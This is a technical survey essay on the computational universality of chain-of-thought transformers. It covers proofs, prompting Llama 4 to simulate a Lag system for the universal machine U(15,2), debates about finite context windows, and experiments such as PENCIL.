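*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed more steps, once the limit is at least *n*, the length of the input. Some problems can be solved in about *n*^1.01 steps but not in about *n*, and the same holds for larger limits and any exponent above 1. Unlike the claim about the five cups, this result needs no unproved conjecture. It rests on a 1965 theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems if they get more time. Translating from transformers to Turing machines and back is inefficient, and on its own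 shows only that *t*⁹ steps can solve problems that *t* steps can't. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding the input with meaningless symbols. A given number of steps is a smaller power of the input length when the input is longer, so a separation between large limits carries over to smaller ones.

Li and colleagues instead proved that transformers can simulate circuits by writing one token for each gate. Their transformers keep constant precision and use softmax attention, but the position encodings contain the circuit's wiring, and each input length may need a new model. With a separate circuit for each length, it is possible to solve even some problems that no Turing machine can, because the answers can be built into the circuits. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the value of serial steps than for a single machine that handles inputs of any size.

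### One transformer for all programs

In the constructions so far, the weights contain the rule table of one particular machine, so a different procedure needs a different network. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that one fixed, finite transformer is enough if the prompt supplies the procedure. For every computable function, there is a prompt that makes this transformer compute it on inputs of any length.

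The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes that hold only 0s and 1s. The machine can move a head one square left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current square holds a 0 (or a 1), and halt. Leaving aside the way the proof encodes blanks and where it puts the head at the start, a program that adds one to a binary number looks like this:

```
0  if the square holds 0, go to 5
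1  write 0
2  move left
3  if the square holds 0, go to 5
4  if the square holds 1, go to 1
5  write 1
6  halt
```

The transformer executes instructions one at a time and uses the tokens it has written to recover the state of the tapes. Simulating *t* steps of a Turing machine takes on the order of *t* log *t* tokens. The proof assumes hard attention and exact arithmetic, with precision that grows logarithmically with the length of the run.

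Qiu and colleagues rule out some trivial explanations of the result. The network is finite, so it cannot have memorised all of the infinitely many functions. The prompt is also finite, so it cannot contain the answers for infinitely many inputs. The software that converts the input into tokens and reads off the answer runs in time proportional to their length, which is too little to do the computing itself.

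This theorem comes the closest of these to the idea of a general-purpose processor that takes new instructions at run time. However, the instructions must be in the machine's own code, and the network can't process an English request such as "add one".

### Fixed sizes, softmax attention and low precision

Many of the proofs so far let something inside the model grow with the computation, usually its precision. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep both the precision and the number of parameters fixed, so only the context window has to grow. (Whether a model with a finite window can be universal is a separate dispute.) They proved that the window has to be only about as long as the tape the computation uses. For the many problems that take a very long time but little space, this is much shorter than a window that holds every step.

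Their construction treats the window as a queue. At each step the model reads the oldest token, which then drops out, and adds a new one at the end. A machine with a single queue can simulate a Turing machine by storing the tape in a circle, but it may have to pass the whole tape through the queue to make one change. With 1,000 squares in use, one step of the Turing machine can take around 1,000 tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this slowdown by using many queues of different lengths. The slowdown is then the tape length raised to a small power, which shrinks as the total number of attention heads grows. With 6,000 heads, which is within the range of current models, the slowdown is at most a factor of about 2, ignoring constant factors, for any tape that could physically exist.

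Softmax attention was harder to deal with because it blurs the exact look-ups on which the simulations rely. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the look-ups by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape, only a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. This suits softmax attention, which is good at counting tokens. Without information about positions, the method works for inputs such as a number written as a row of strokes, but it cannot recognise palindromes. With relative position encodings, which depend on the distance between tokens, it works for any input. However, a counter machine has to store the contents of a tape as one number, and 20 binary digits already allow numbers up to about a million, so the number of tokens can grow exponentially with the length of the simulated run.

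*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives the construction closest to the models people use. It combines softmax attention with heavy rounding and needs only a constant number of tokens per machine step, but the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the run's length. Almost every value inside the network is −1, 0 or 1, and extra feed-forward layers round slightly inexact values to the nearest of the three. By Brösamle and Eckstein's calculation, a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, while rounding can break the earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. They also wrote a program that compiles Turing machines into transformers, and tested it on random machines.

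The next table compares the cost of simulating *t* steps of a Turing machine that uses *s* squares of tape.

| Construction | Attention | What grows, besides the text | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Precision | About *t* |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Width, with a new model for each length | About *t* log *t* |
| Qiu and colleagues | Hard | Precision | About *t* log *t* |
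| Li and Wang, one queue | Hard | Nothing | About *t* × *s* |
| Li and Wang, many queues | Hard | Nothing | About *t* × a small power of *s* |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Precision | Exponential in *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Depth and width, and precision very slowly | About *t* |

No row has softmax attention, a model of fixed size and a cheap simulation all at once.

### The cost of simulating an ordinary computer

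Even at one token per Turing machine step, a transformer may have to write many tokens, because Turing machines are slow. The head moves one square at a time, so reaching a distant square takes many steps. An ordinary computer can access any memory address directly. The standard model of such a computer is the Word RAM, whose memory consists of numbered cells, each large enough to hold the address of any other. It can sort *n* items in about *n* log *n* steps, whereas a Turing machine with one tape needs at least about *n*²/log *n*. In general, a Turing machine can take about *t*² steps to run a Word RAM program of *t* steps.

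Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, have the transformer write each change to memory as an address and a value instead of simulating a Turing machine. If a memory cell holds *w* bits, an instruction takes on the order of *w* tokens, or *w*² if the program can multiply and divide. Little improvement is possible in text, because writing a *w*-bit number takes a number of tokens proportional to *w*.

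Ignoring constant factors, a program that executes a million instructions with 20-bit cells could take a trillion tokens to run through a Turing machine. The direct method takes about 20 million tokens, or 400 million with multiplication. Even 20 million tokens would fill a million-token window twenty times, while a laptop's chip executes a million instructions in less than a millisecond.

The direct simulation also has conditions. The version that uses only a transformer and writes ordinary tokens needs a wider network, with additional parameters, for longer computations. Li, Svete and colleagues give two other versions with fixed parameters. One passes vectors instead of tokens from step to step, so it no longer executes the procedure in written text. The other keeps the tokens but adds a recurrent layer, which carries a running state along the sequence, so the network is no longer purely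 a transformer.

### From possible weights to trained ones

All these simulations show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that any model in use has them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limits on what a transformer can compute apply to every set of weights, including those that training produces, while the positive results concern weights designed for the purpose.

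Jiang and colleagues partly close this gap. They prove that a learning procedure given all inputs up to a sufficient length will settle on a transformer that is correct at every length. But this idealised procedure searches for the simplest transformer that fits the data, and nobody trains models that way. Actual training adjusts the weights in small steps and can miss a solution that exists.

To test what training actually finds, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search program, which fills in cells and backtracks when it gets stuck. A six-layer model that kept the whole record of its steps in its context window did badly on long puzzles, even ones within the lengths it had trained on. Adding two layers fixed this. Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, although precision is the thing that has to grow in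 the older proofs.

Other models in the study periodically wrote a summary of the search and continued from the summary alone. One such model, with 12 layers, was trained only on puzzles the search program can solve within 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each take one million to nine million tokens. So training can produce a transformer that executes a procedure accurately for a very long time. But this model learned a single procedure from a vast number of examples, and a user could not give it a different one in the prompt.

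Nobody has yet reported training a network to behave like the programmable transformer of Qiu and colleagues, and their proof gives no reason to expect that ordinary training on text would produce one. Showing that an existing language model is universal requires working with the weights it already has. Lewandowski and colleagues do this by prompting a public model to run a string-rewriting machine called a Lag system.

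## Prompting an existing model to simulate a universal machine

Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and Google DeepMind, looks for prompts that make an existing model simulate a universal machine without changing its weights. He and his colleagues have published three versions of this work since 2023, and each later version fixes a weakness in the one before it.

### A model with an external memory

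A deterministic model with a fixed context window can receive only finitely many inputs, so on its own it cannot run every algorithm. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) therefore connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a dictionary, a store of named values that can grow without limit. The dictionary held a Turing machine's tape, the position of its head, and one prompt for each of its states.

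The machine was U(15,2), which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states and two symbols, and is among the smallest universal machines known. In state A, for instance, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, entering state B if the symbol was a 0 and staying in A if it was a 1. The prompt for state A gives both outcomes with a condition between them. Before sending the prompt, a small program copies the symbol under the head into the condition, which becomes "if 0==1" or "if 1==1", and the model has to write out the outcome that applies. The program then extracts the new symbol, the move and the next state from the reply, updates the dictionary and sends the next prompt.

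U(15,2) has 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried them all, and the model answered every one correctly. He also described its behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to conditions that included an "else".

In this set-up, the model only judged whether two digits were equal and copied a line. The program found the right square, wrote to it and added or subtracted one to move the head. Schuurmans restricted the program to operations a finite automaton can perform, so that it could not be universal by itself. But a year later, he and two colleagues wrote that such parsers "offload computational responsibility from the language model".

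### Lag systems

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the dictionary and the parsers by replacing the Turing machine with a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a single string of symbols and a list of rules. Each rule gives a short sequence to match and an output. At every step the system finds the rule that matches the front of the string, appends the rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. It halts when no rule matches. With the rules ab→b and bb→a, the string abb develops like this:

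| String | Matching rule | Next string |
|---|---|---|
| abb | ab→b | bbb |
| bbb | bb→a | bba |
| bba | bb→a | baa |
| baa | None | Halts |

Language models are similar to Lag systems in that both read some symbols and append others. The main difference is that a Lag system reads the oldest symbols and writes at the other end, whereas a language model in ordinary decoding continues the text it has just read.

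As in Li and Wang's queue construction, the string serves as a circular tape. Suppose a star marks the position of the head, and each step moves the first symbol to the end of the string, with a star if the second symbol has one and without a star otherwise.

```
a  b  c* d
b  c* d  a
c* d  a  b*
d  a  b* c
a  b* c  d
```

After four steps the letters are back in order and the star has moved one place to the left. Moving it to the right is much harder. Each rule depends only on the first symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so information can travel only leftwards, and a signal to move right has to go around the whole circle. The difficulty is detecting when to stop, so Schuurmans and colleagues leave one marker at the starting point and send two others round the circle, a fast one and a slow one that advances one place per lap of the fast one. When the slow marker appears immediately to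 the right of the starting point, another signal goes round to fix the head there.

On a string of *n* symbols, a move to the left takes 2*n* steps and a move to the right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. For 100 symbols, a left move takes 200 steps and a right move takes 980,400. Each move is a single step of U(15,2), which needs many steps to imitate one step of the machine a user wants to run.

A few rules append two symbols instead of one, which adds a blank square when the head reaches the end of the tape. Without these rules, the string would never change length, and the system could not be universal. To allow for outputs of either length, Schuurmans and colleagues let the model write until it produces a special halt symbol, which the software discards. They call this extended autoregressive decoding.

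### The proof by simulation

The 30-entry table of U(15,2) becomes a much longer list when translated into a Lag system, because each symbol has to combine a tape symbol, the machine's state if the head is there, and any marker passing through. The 2024 version had 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all of them correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues use a shorter list of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and 14 of the rules append two symbols. A later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro passed that check too, but Google has since retired it, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test. The researchers therefore switched to Llama 4, whose weights are public, and promised to publish their prompt and code.

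The researchers represented each Lag symbol as a pair of tokens. They put the complete list of rules into a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places in front of every input. An automated search produced the prompt's final wording by trying one version after another, using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback, until the model got all 1,857 right. The researchers ran the model at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always takes the top-scoring token.

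| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Flan-U-PaLM 540B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 4 |
| Where the tape is | In a dictionary | In the string of tokens | In the string of tokens |
| Cases checked | 29 | 2,027 | 1,857 |
| What other software does | Fetches symbols, interprets replies, stores values, moves the head | Presents two symbols at a time, appends the reply, drops the halt symbol | The same as in 2024 |

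The 1,857 checks are meant to establish that the model will execute any program correctly for any length of time. They can do so because the model's input at every step is just the same system prompt followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. Even the millionth input is therefore one that the researchers have already tested, with no accumulated history that could cause an error. Correctness then follows by induction. If the string is correct after some number of steps, its first two symbols match one of the rules, the model gives the same output as in the test, and the string is correct after the next step as well.

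The guarantee for this simulation is complete, but it covers only this one way of running the model. In the long additions and program traces described earlier, each new line lengthens the text and gives the model an input that nobody has tested, so success on a thousand lines does not guarantee success on the next.

The proof also has a small gap in how a run ends. A Lag system halts when no rule matches, so the 2024 construction includes no rule for the halting state of U(15,2). A language model always outputs something, so some other check or an additional rule has to stop the run.

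### The assumption that the same input gives the same output

The induction fails if the model answers an input correctly in the test and differently later. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services return different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, which should prevent this. Computers round arithmetic results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, which occasionally changes the top-scoring token. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. In the company's test, described in tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, and the first difference appeared around the 103rd token.

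Replies in the Lag system are only a few tokens long, so small differences have fewer chances to affect them. But a run needs an enormous number of replies. If the model got one reply in ten million wrong, a run on a 100-symbol string would fail, on average, after about ten moves to the right.

Engineers can solve this problem by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of how busy the server is. Anyone can run Llama 4 this way because its weights are public, so determinism is a reasonable assumption for the 2026 result. The assumption was weaker for Gemini, which outsiders could use only through Google's service. Testing a laptop's chip requires the same kind of assumption, since no finite test would tell us much if the chip's adder changed its answers from day to day.

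### Networks with no training

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with what they called an extreme conjecture, that almost any language model with random weights is already a universal computer and that training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this by randomly setting and then freezing the weights of three kinds of small network, one using attention, one recurrent, and one that adjusts some of its own weights as it processes input.

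A random network has learned no language, so a system prompt would be useless. The researchers instead trained an encoder network, which turns each Lag symbol into a vector for the random network, and a decoder network, which turns vectors back into symbols. The random network takes the vectors for two symbols and produces a new vector, which the software rounds to the nearest vector in the code. Training adjusts the code until the result is right for every rule. With vectors of 64 numbers, this worked for all 30 random starting points of every design, in some cases after 1,000 rounds of training.

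The random network may not be responsible for the result. Its weights were random, so nothing in it depends on U(15,2), and the system prompt was empty. The information about which output belongs to which pair must therefore have come from the encoder and decoder, which the researchers trained on all 1,857 rules at once. The code has about 16,000 adjustable numbers (250 vectors of 64, including the one for the halt symbol), which gives it a lot of freedom to fit 1,857 rules. The researchers held back no rules to test whether the code would also work for cases outside its training.

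Lewandowski and colleagues regard the code as a mere renaming of symbols, since each symbol has its own vector and the decoder can always recover the original. It is a renaming, but training selected the names because they make the random network give the right answers.

However, the random network must be combining symbols, because the encoder handles them one at a time and the correct output often depends on two. In the star example, whether b gets a star depends on c.

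An independent study, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024), helps separate the network's contribution from that of the vectors used for its inputs and outputs. The researchers froze random two-layer transformers and trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions and the output vectors for tokens. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the models added ten-digit numbers, balanced brackets and looked up items in a list with 100% accuracy. They also added pairs of numbers modulo 199 (keeping only the remainder after division by 199) and got every answer right on pairs absent from training. Vectors that only stored answers could not do that, so the random network must perform some computation useful for addition.

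Results were very different when Zhong and Andreas had the models memorise a table that assigned a randomly chosen number to each pair of numbers. They point out that the trained vectors have to specify the whole function here. A random transformer with vectors of 128 numbers learned 4.5% of the table's 262,144 entries, while a fully trained one of the same size learned 80.5%.

The Lag rules are more regular than a random table but less regular than addition. For example, the rules for passing a marker along are the same whatever the tape symbols are. However, the researchers checked only the entries they had trained on. The experiment shows that universality is possible without training the main network, but not that the network had the ability before anyone trained anything, because a search through possible codes replaced ordinary training.

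### Table lookup and the outside program

With Llama 4, the rules are in the system prompt, and the model has to find the line that begins with the two symbols and copy what follows. Replacing the model with the list of rules would give the same run. Schuurmans and colleagues prove a general version of this by showing that extended decoding can simulate any Turing machine with a 4-gram model, which is a table that picks each token from the three before it. For the rules that append one symbol, Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, prove the converse, that for any table from pairs of symbols to single symbols, some transformer can reproduce it.

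This is no objection to the claim of universality, since U(15,2) is itself a table with 30 entries, and every universal machine gets its power from repeating simple steps on a memory that can grow. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that the power does not belong to any particular kind of network, and the title of their paper attributes it to decoding. But if a table would pass the same test, passing it is not evidence of reasoning, or of anything else that distinguishes a language model from a table. Universality is also common in ordinary software. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an essay on accidental examples, argues that it is difficult to write a useful system that is not Turing-complete.

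The model can consult a list of 1,857 unfamiliar rules without a mistake, which is a considerable advance on 2023, when handling "else" was too difficult. This is weaker evidence of reliability in general, because the search kept changing the prompt until the errors on this particular list disappeared.

Another worry is the outside program, which stores the string, shows the model two symbols at a time, removes halt symbols and puts each reply at the end. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that their way of decoding "might seem peculiar", since models learn to predict the next token rather than one at the far end of a long string, but they say it reduces to ordinary decoding whenever the text fits in the context window. Lewandowski and colleagues add that ordinary chat software already checks for a halt symbol, and that streaming systems use similar sliding windows.

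The first reply does not apply to the actual proof. Llama 4's context window could hold many short strings in full, but in the proof each prompt contains only two symbols of the string. If the prompt contained the entire string, as it does in a chat, the model's inputs would no longer be limited to the 1,857 tested ones.

On the other hand, the program cannot be doing the computation itself, because it has no access to the rules and performs the same few movements whatever the symbols are, apart from recognising the halt symbol. This objection applies much more to the 2023 program, which did arithmetic on the head's position. The newer program mainly contributes an unlimited memory and a fixed order of access to it. Cui and colleagues argue that such context management affects the power of the whole system more than the transformer does.

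### Programmability and failures of prompting

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds programmability but not computational power. In a conference talk, *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans (2025) similarly said that combining natural language and formal computation in one model doesn't change what is computable but offers new ways to get the behaviour one wants. The experiments support this view if "power" means universality under a freely chosen code, since the trained and untrained networks both run U(15,2) and can therefore compute the same things.

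Llama 4 and a random network also differ in how they are programmed. Llama 4 received its rules as text that a person can read and edit, whereas the user of a random network would have to train a new code for each new set of rules. Llama 4 was still not easy to program, because even after its natural-language training, the researchers needed an automated search to find a prompt that worked.

The researchers also argue that, because universality means a suitable prompt exists for every computable task, the failures at planning and logic that sceptics cite can in principle be attributed to the prompt. But to solve a Sudoku this way, someone would have to write a solver as a Turing machine, encode it in 0s and 1s for U(15,2), feed the result to Llama 4 two symbols at a time, wait through a vast number of steps, and decode the answer. The theorem does not show that a working prompt exists in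 English, or that any kind of prompt would work in an ordinary chat within the context window.

The argument also proves too much, because a 4-gram table is universal under the same decoding. The table's inability to solve a Sudoku would then count as a failure of prompting, which is not a helpful description. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that good prompts can be very hard to find and that some computations take too long to be practical. It is still true, more narrowly, that a failure with one prompt does not prove that the model is incapable of the task under every prompt and every way of running it.

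Programming a model can take less work than this. In 2024, SpellcraftAI's *Opus as a Turing Machine* gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, examples of tapes without stating the rules behind them. Opus had to infer the rules and apply them to new tapes. The project reports 100% accuracy on 24-step solutions to A::B, a small rewriting puzzle. Opus also ran Rule 110 for 12 steps on a tape of 12 tokens. In Rule 110, each cell in a row of 0s and 1s gets a new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The rule has only eight cases, yet it is universal on an unlimited row with a suitable starting pattern. Schuurmans considered it for his 2023 paper before choosing U(15,2).

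A row of 12 cells has only 4,096 possible states, so this run was not a universal computation, and the project had not measured accuracy on Rule 110 over large runs. Opus learned its procedure from examples, which is much closer to how people hope to program a language model. The Lag system is a very awkward way to program the model, but unlike the Opus approach, it comes with a proof that every step will be right as long as the same input always gives the same output.

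## Whether a model with a finite context window can be universal

Most of the proofs about written steps use a context window that grows with the length of the run, and the Lag-system proof stores nearly all of its string outside the model. The models people use have a fixed window and compute with a fixed number of bits. Some researchers therefore accept the proofs but deny that they apply to those models.

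### One model or a family of models

Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023, revised 2024) is an essay on sixteen papers that seem to prove transformers universal. By Akhlaghpour's count, five wrongly claim universality for their models, eight achieve it only by changing something essential about the transformer, and three make no such claim but invite the misreading. (Some papers fall into more than one group.)

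The first version also made a much simpler argument, that a transformer cannot be universal because it has a maximum window and a finite-state machine can therefore simulate it. Akhlaghpour withdrew this argument after two readers pointed out that nothing in the design sets a maximum. The same weights can process a text of any length, though perhaps badly.

The essay inspired work by Cui and colleagues, who take the context window's limit into account. They distinguish a fixed system, in which one trained model handles every input, from a scaling family, which uses models with longer windows or more precise arithmetic for longer inputs. Only a fixed system matches the way people use language models. All the proofs they survey that scale the transformer need a growing window, and only two of them keep the precision constant.

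They compare these proofs to a result about circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in *t* steps, then for each input length a circuit of at most about *t*² gates solves it too. This does not make any single circuit universal, because a longer input needs a different circuit.

The comparison fits some of the proofs better than others. Circuits for different input lengths can have completely different wiring, and Li and colleagues' transformers may similarly need new position encodings for each length. By contrast, Brösamle and Eckstein note that the number of parameters stays constant in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. The window and the precision grow, but the precision grows by only roughly one bit each time the text doubles in length. Akhlaghpour regards adding precision as no different from moving a program to a computer with more memory.

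Cui and colleagues count both as changes to the model. On their conference poster, they concede that a longer window usually doesn't change the number of parameters, but reply that a model that works in a short window may not work reliably in a longer one. This is true of trained models, which often get worse beyond the lengths they were trained on. It is a weaker objection to a proof, where the designer chooses weights that work at every length.

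### What the context manager contributes

Cui and colleagues define a fixed system as a transformer, a decoding rule and a context manager, which stores the text and chooses what goes into the window. A manager that could run Python would make the system universal even with a useless model, so they allow the manager only simple operations, such as taking tokens from the front of a string and adding tokens at the back.

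One common method is to summarise, and coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex have a command for this. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a short summary, which replaces the text it covers, and the manager then brings in more of the input. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system can recognise only regular languages, those that a finite-state machine can recognise. Everything the system keeps from the text it has read must fit into the window, and the rest of the input is still unread, so a machine with a fixed amount of working memory can imitate it.

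This rules out checking whether two strings of arbitrary length match. Suppose the system reads one string, then a separator, then a second string. If its memory holds three bits, it has eight possible states, but there are sixteen strings of four bits, so at least two of them must leave the memory in the same state at the separator. If the second string is one of those two, the system will give the same answer whichever of them it read first, although only one matches. With more memory, the same failure occurs with longer strings. For the same reason, the system cannot recognise palindromes of every length or check every sum of two binary numbers.

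The limit applies only to a model that reads its input once. An assistant that could reopen a file at any position could compare two long strings character by character, remembering only its position. The number of digits needed to record that position grows with the file, but twenty would be enough for any file that exists. Most coding assistants can reread files and write new ones, so the theorem is a poor guide to what they can do.

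The next method appends tokens instead of summarising, as in the Lag-system simulation, but every step adds exactly one token, so the stored string stays as long as the input. Cui and colleagues prove that this system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to its input length. Such a machine can simulate the system by copying the string onto its tape and computing each token there. For the converse, they use a result from Schuurmans and colleagues that a table reading two symbols and writing one can simulate any such machine, and prove that a transformer can reproduce any such table.

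A system of this kind can compare two strings of any length, but it cannot solve problems that need much more memory than their input takes up. A user could provide more memory by adding blank tokens to the prompt, but would have to know in advance how many the run would need.

As in the Lag system, letting the model write two tokens in a step makes the system universal. Cui and colleagues show how to do this without changing ordinary decoding. The manager gives the model the same two symbols twice, first with a marker for the first output token and then with a marker for the second. The manager then appends both tokens and removes one token from the front.

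| Context manager | Storage outside the window | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises old text | The unread input | At most a finite-state machine |
| Appends one token per step | A string as long as the input | A Turing machine with tape proportional to the input |
| Appends up to two tokens per step | A string that can grow | Any Turing machine |
| Reads and writes an outside memory | A memory that can grow | Any Turing machine |

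These results support Cui and colleagues' view that context management matters more than the transformer. This is not very surprising, because a fixed transformer can supply only a finite set of rules, and the growing memory that universality requires has to come from somewhere else.

### Arithmetic on inputs of every length

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard transformer with fixed weights and precision cannot make use of an unlimited context window, even if it can attend to the whole text and write any number of steps. The objection would be much weaker if it could. The proof applies to transformers that use softmax attention and a common way of encoding positions as angles.

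Qiao and colleagues prove that no model with fixed precision gives the right answer for every sum in the series 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Each sum has a different answer, so the model would have to distinguish any number of repetitions. With fixed precision, the rounded angles that mark the positions eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero.

They also consider a transformer with unlimited precision. Softmax attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens, and in a given network the attention scores cannot differ by more than a certain amount. In a text of *n* tokens, each token therefore gets a weight of at most a constant divided by *n*, so changing one token has a small effect. Each further layer can collect this effect from many positions, which adds a factor of log *n*. In a network with *L* layers, the change affects the final scores by at most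 a constant times (log *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*. With two layers, this bound is 500 times smaller at a million tokens than at a thousand.

In arithmetic, changing one digit usually changes the answer, so a model given two long sums that differ in one digit must at some point write different tokens. Until then, the texts differ only in that digit, so the model's scores for the next token are almost the same in both. It therefore cannot strongly prefer one token in the first text and another in the second. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no fixed transformer can do arithmetic at every length if the top token must always outscore the second by some fixed margin. The proofs that use hard attention avoid this problem because a single token can receive all the attention weight, however long the text is.

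The margin matters when the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their scores, because near-ties then cause mistakes. Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token, however small its lead. For greedy decoding, Qiao and colleagues prove only that training has zero probability of producing a correct model if it spreads its results smoothly over the possible weights and there are few acceptable ways to write out the intermediate steps. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision can be universal without such assumptions.

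None of this limits large models in practice. With 100 layers, the bound rises until the text is about 10⁴³ tokens long, and then falls. Qiao and colleagues show that at every depth some transformers come close to the bound, so depth can delay the loss of sensitivity until the text is very long.

An agent with external memory can be universal even if its context window is finite. In Qiao and colleagues' construction, the memory holds a Turing machine's tape as a string, with a marker for the machine's state just before the symbol under the head. A simple tool cuts out the marker and the symbols on either side of it. A transformer rewrites this short piece, moving the marker left or right as the machine's rules require, and another tool puts it back. The piece stays the same size however long the tape gets, so the transformer's size and precision depend only on the machine being simulated.

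Qiao and colleagues also compared an agent with ordinary chain of thought on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations. The agent's model chose and calculated each operation, while its tools only fetched the numbers and wrote back the result. At 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was higher than chain of thought's by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agent did no better and sometimes did worse, because each extra call added another chance of error. With GLM-4.5-Air, the agent made 126 mathematical errors over the whole test, compared with 341 for chain of thought, but its formatting errors and cut-off replies totalled 90, compared with 11.

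These expressions would fit easily into any current window, so the experiment does not test the theorems about unlimited length. It is better evidence that small models make fewer mistakes when software keeps track of their place.

### Finite memory in ordinary computers

If finite memory disqualifies a language model from being universal, it should disqualify a laptop as well. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, and so an enormous but finite number of possible states. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes digital computers as approximations of universal machines. Princeton's course notes *Universality* point out that calling them equivalent to Turing machines assumes unlimited storage.

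Commenters argue both sides under *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, a forum post by Noosphere89 (2025). The post quotes an essay from the same site as Akhlaghpour's, which argues that a universal machine's description must not limit its memory, though physics may. A program that factorises numbers may run out of memory on one computer, but the same program will finish on a larger one. A finite-state machine, by contrast, needs a new description to count higher.

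One commenter objected that a computer with *n* bits has at most 2^*n* states, so it must halt or start repeating itself within that many steps. Another said that nobody can extend a real machine without limit, citing the 6502, an early microprocessor whose programs can address only 64 kilobytes. Noosphere89 came to think the dispute was largely about definitions.

The quoted essay's test is more useful because it explains why people write programs for a laptop as if its memory were unlimited. The claim that a finite window makes a model a finite-state machine doesn't, by itself, distinguish the model from a laptop, so it would count equally against calling the laptop general-purpose. Cui and colleagues avoid this problem because they accept that a fixed transformer can belong to a universal system if its outside memory can grow, as they would have to accept about a chip.

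A transformer is easier to compare with a chip than with a whole computer. A chip with no memory attached is not universal either, and engineers connected the 6502 to disk drives despite its memory limit. If the window is the model's only memory, the model counts as universal only if the same weights still work with a longer window. For a trained model, only an experiment can settle this. Hou and colleagues' addition models still worked with a longer window after some training runs but not after others.

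### Erasing finished work

A modern context window of a million tokens can hold about 2 megabytes if the model's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, because each token then carries about 17 bits. That is more than a floppy disk held in the 1990s, and plenty of useful software ran in less memory.

An ordinary computer can overwrite its 2 megabytes any number of times, but a model that only appends uses up its memory as it works. Even if a Turing machine never needs more than ten squares of tape, a model simulating it at one token per step will fill a million-token window in under a million steps. If the model copies out a tape of 1,000 squares at every step, it will fill the window in fewer than a thousand steps.

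*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model erase its working. Suppose the model is looking for values that make a logical formula true. It writes a marker, tries making the first variable true and works through the consequences. It then writes a second marker, the result (say, that this gives no solution) and a third marker. Software recognises this pattern and deletes the working and the markers, leaving only the result. The model then tries making the variable false. It can also start a smaller search inside a larger one, much as one function in a program calls another.

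The researchers trained small transformers on the steps of standard search algorithms. The saving was greatest for formulas in which some variables must work for every value and others for at least one:

| Problem | Longest text without erasing | Longest text with erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding values that make a formula true, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
| Formulas with "for every" and "there is", 10 variables | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
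| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses with 5 attributes each | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

In Einstein's puzzle, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and details such as who owns the fish. The model that could erase, which had 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens, answered 97% of the full-sized puzzles correctly. The same network with an ordinary chain of thought scored 25%, close to guessing. But only 78% of the erasing model's steps matched the algorithm's, so it reached some of its right answers despite executing the algorithm imperfectly. On the "for every" formulas, it answered all 100 test questions correctly and all its steps matched the algorithm's.

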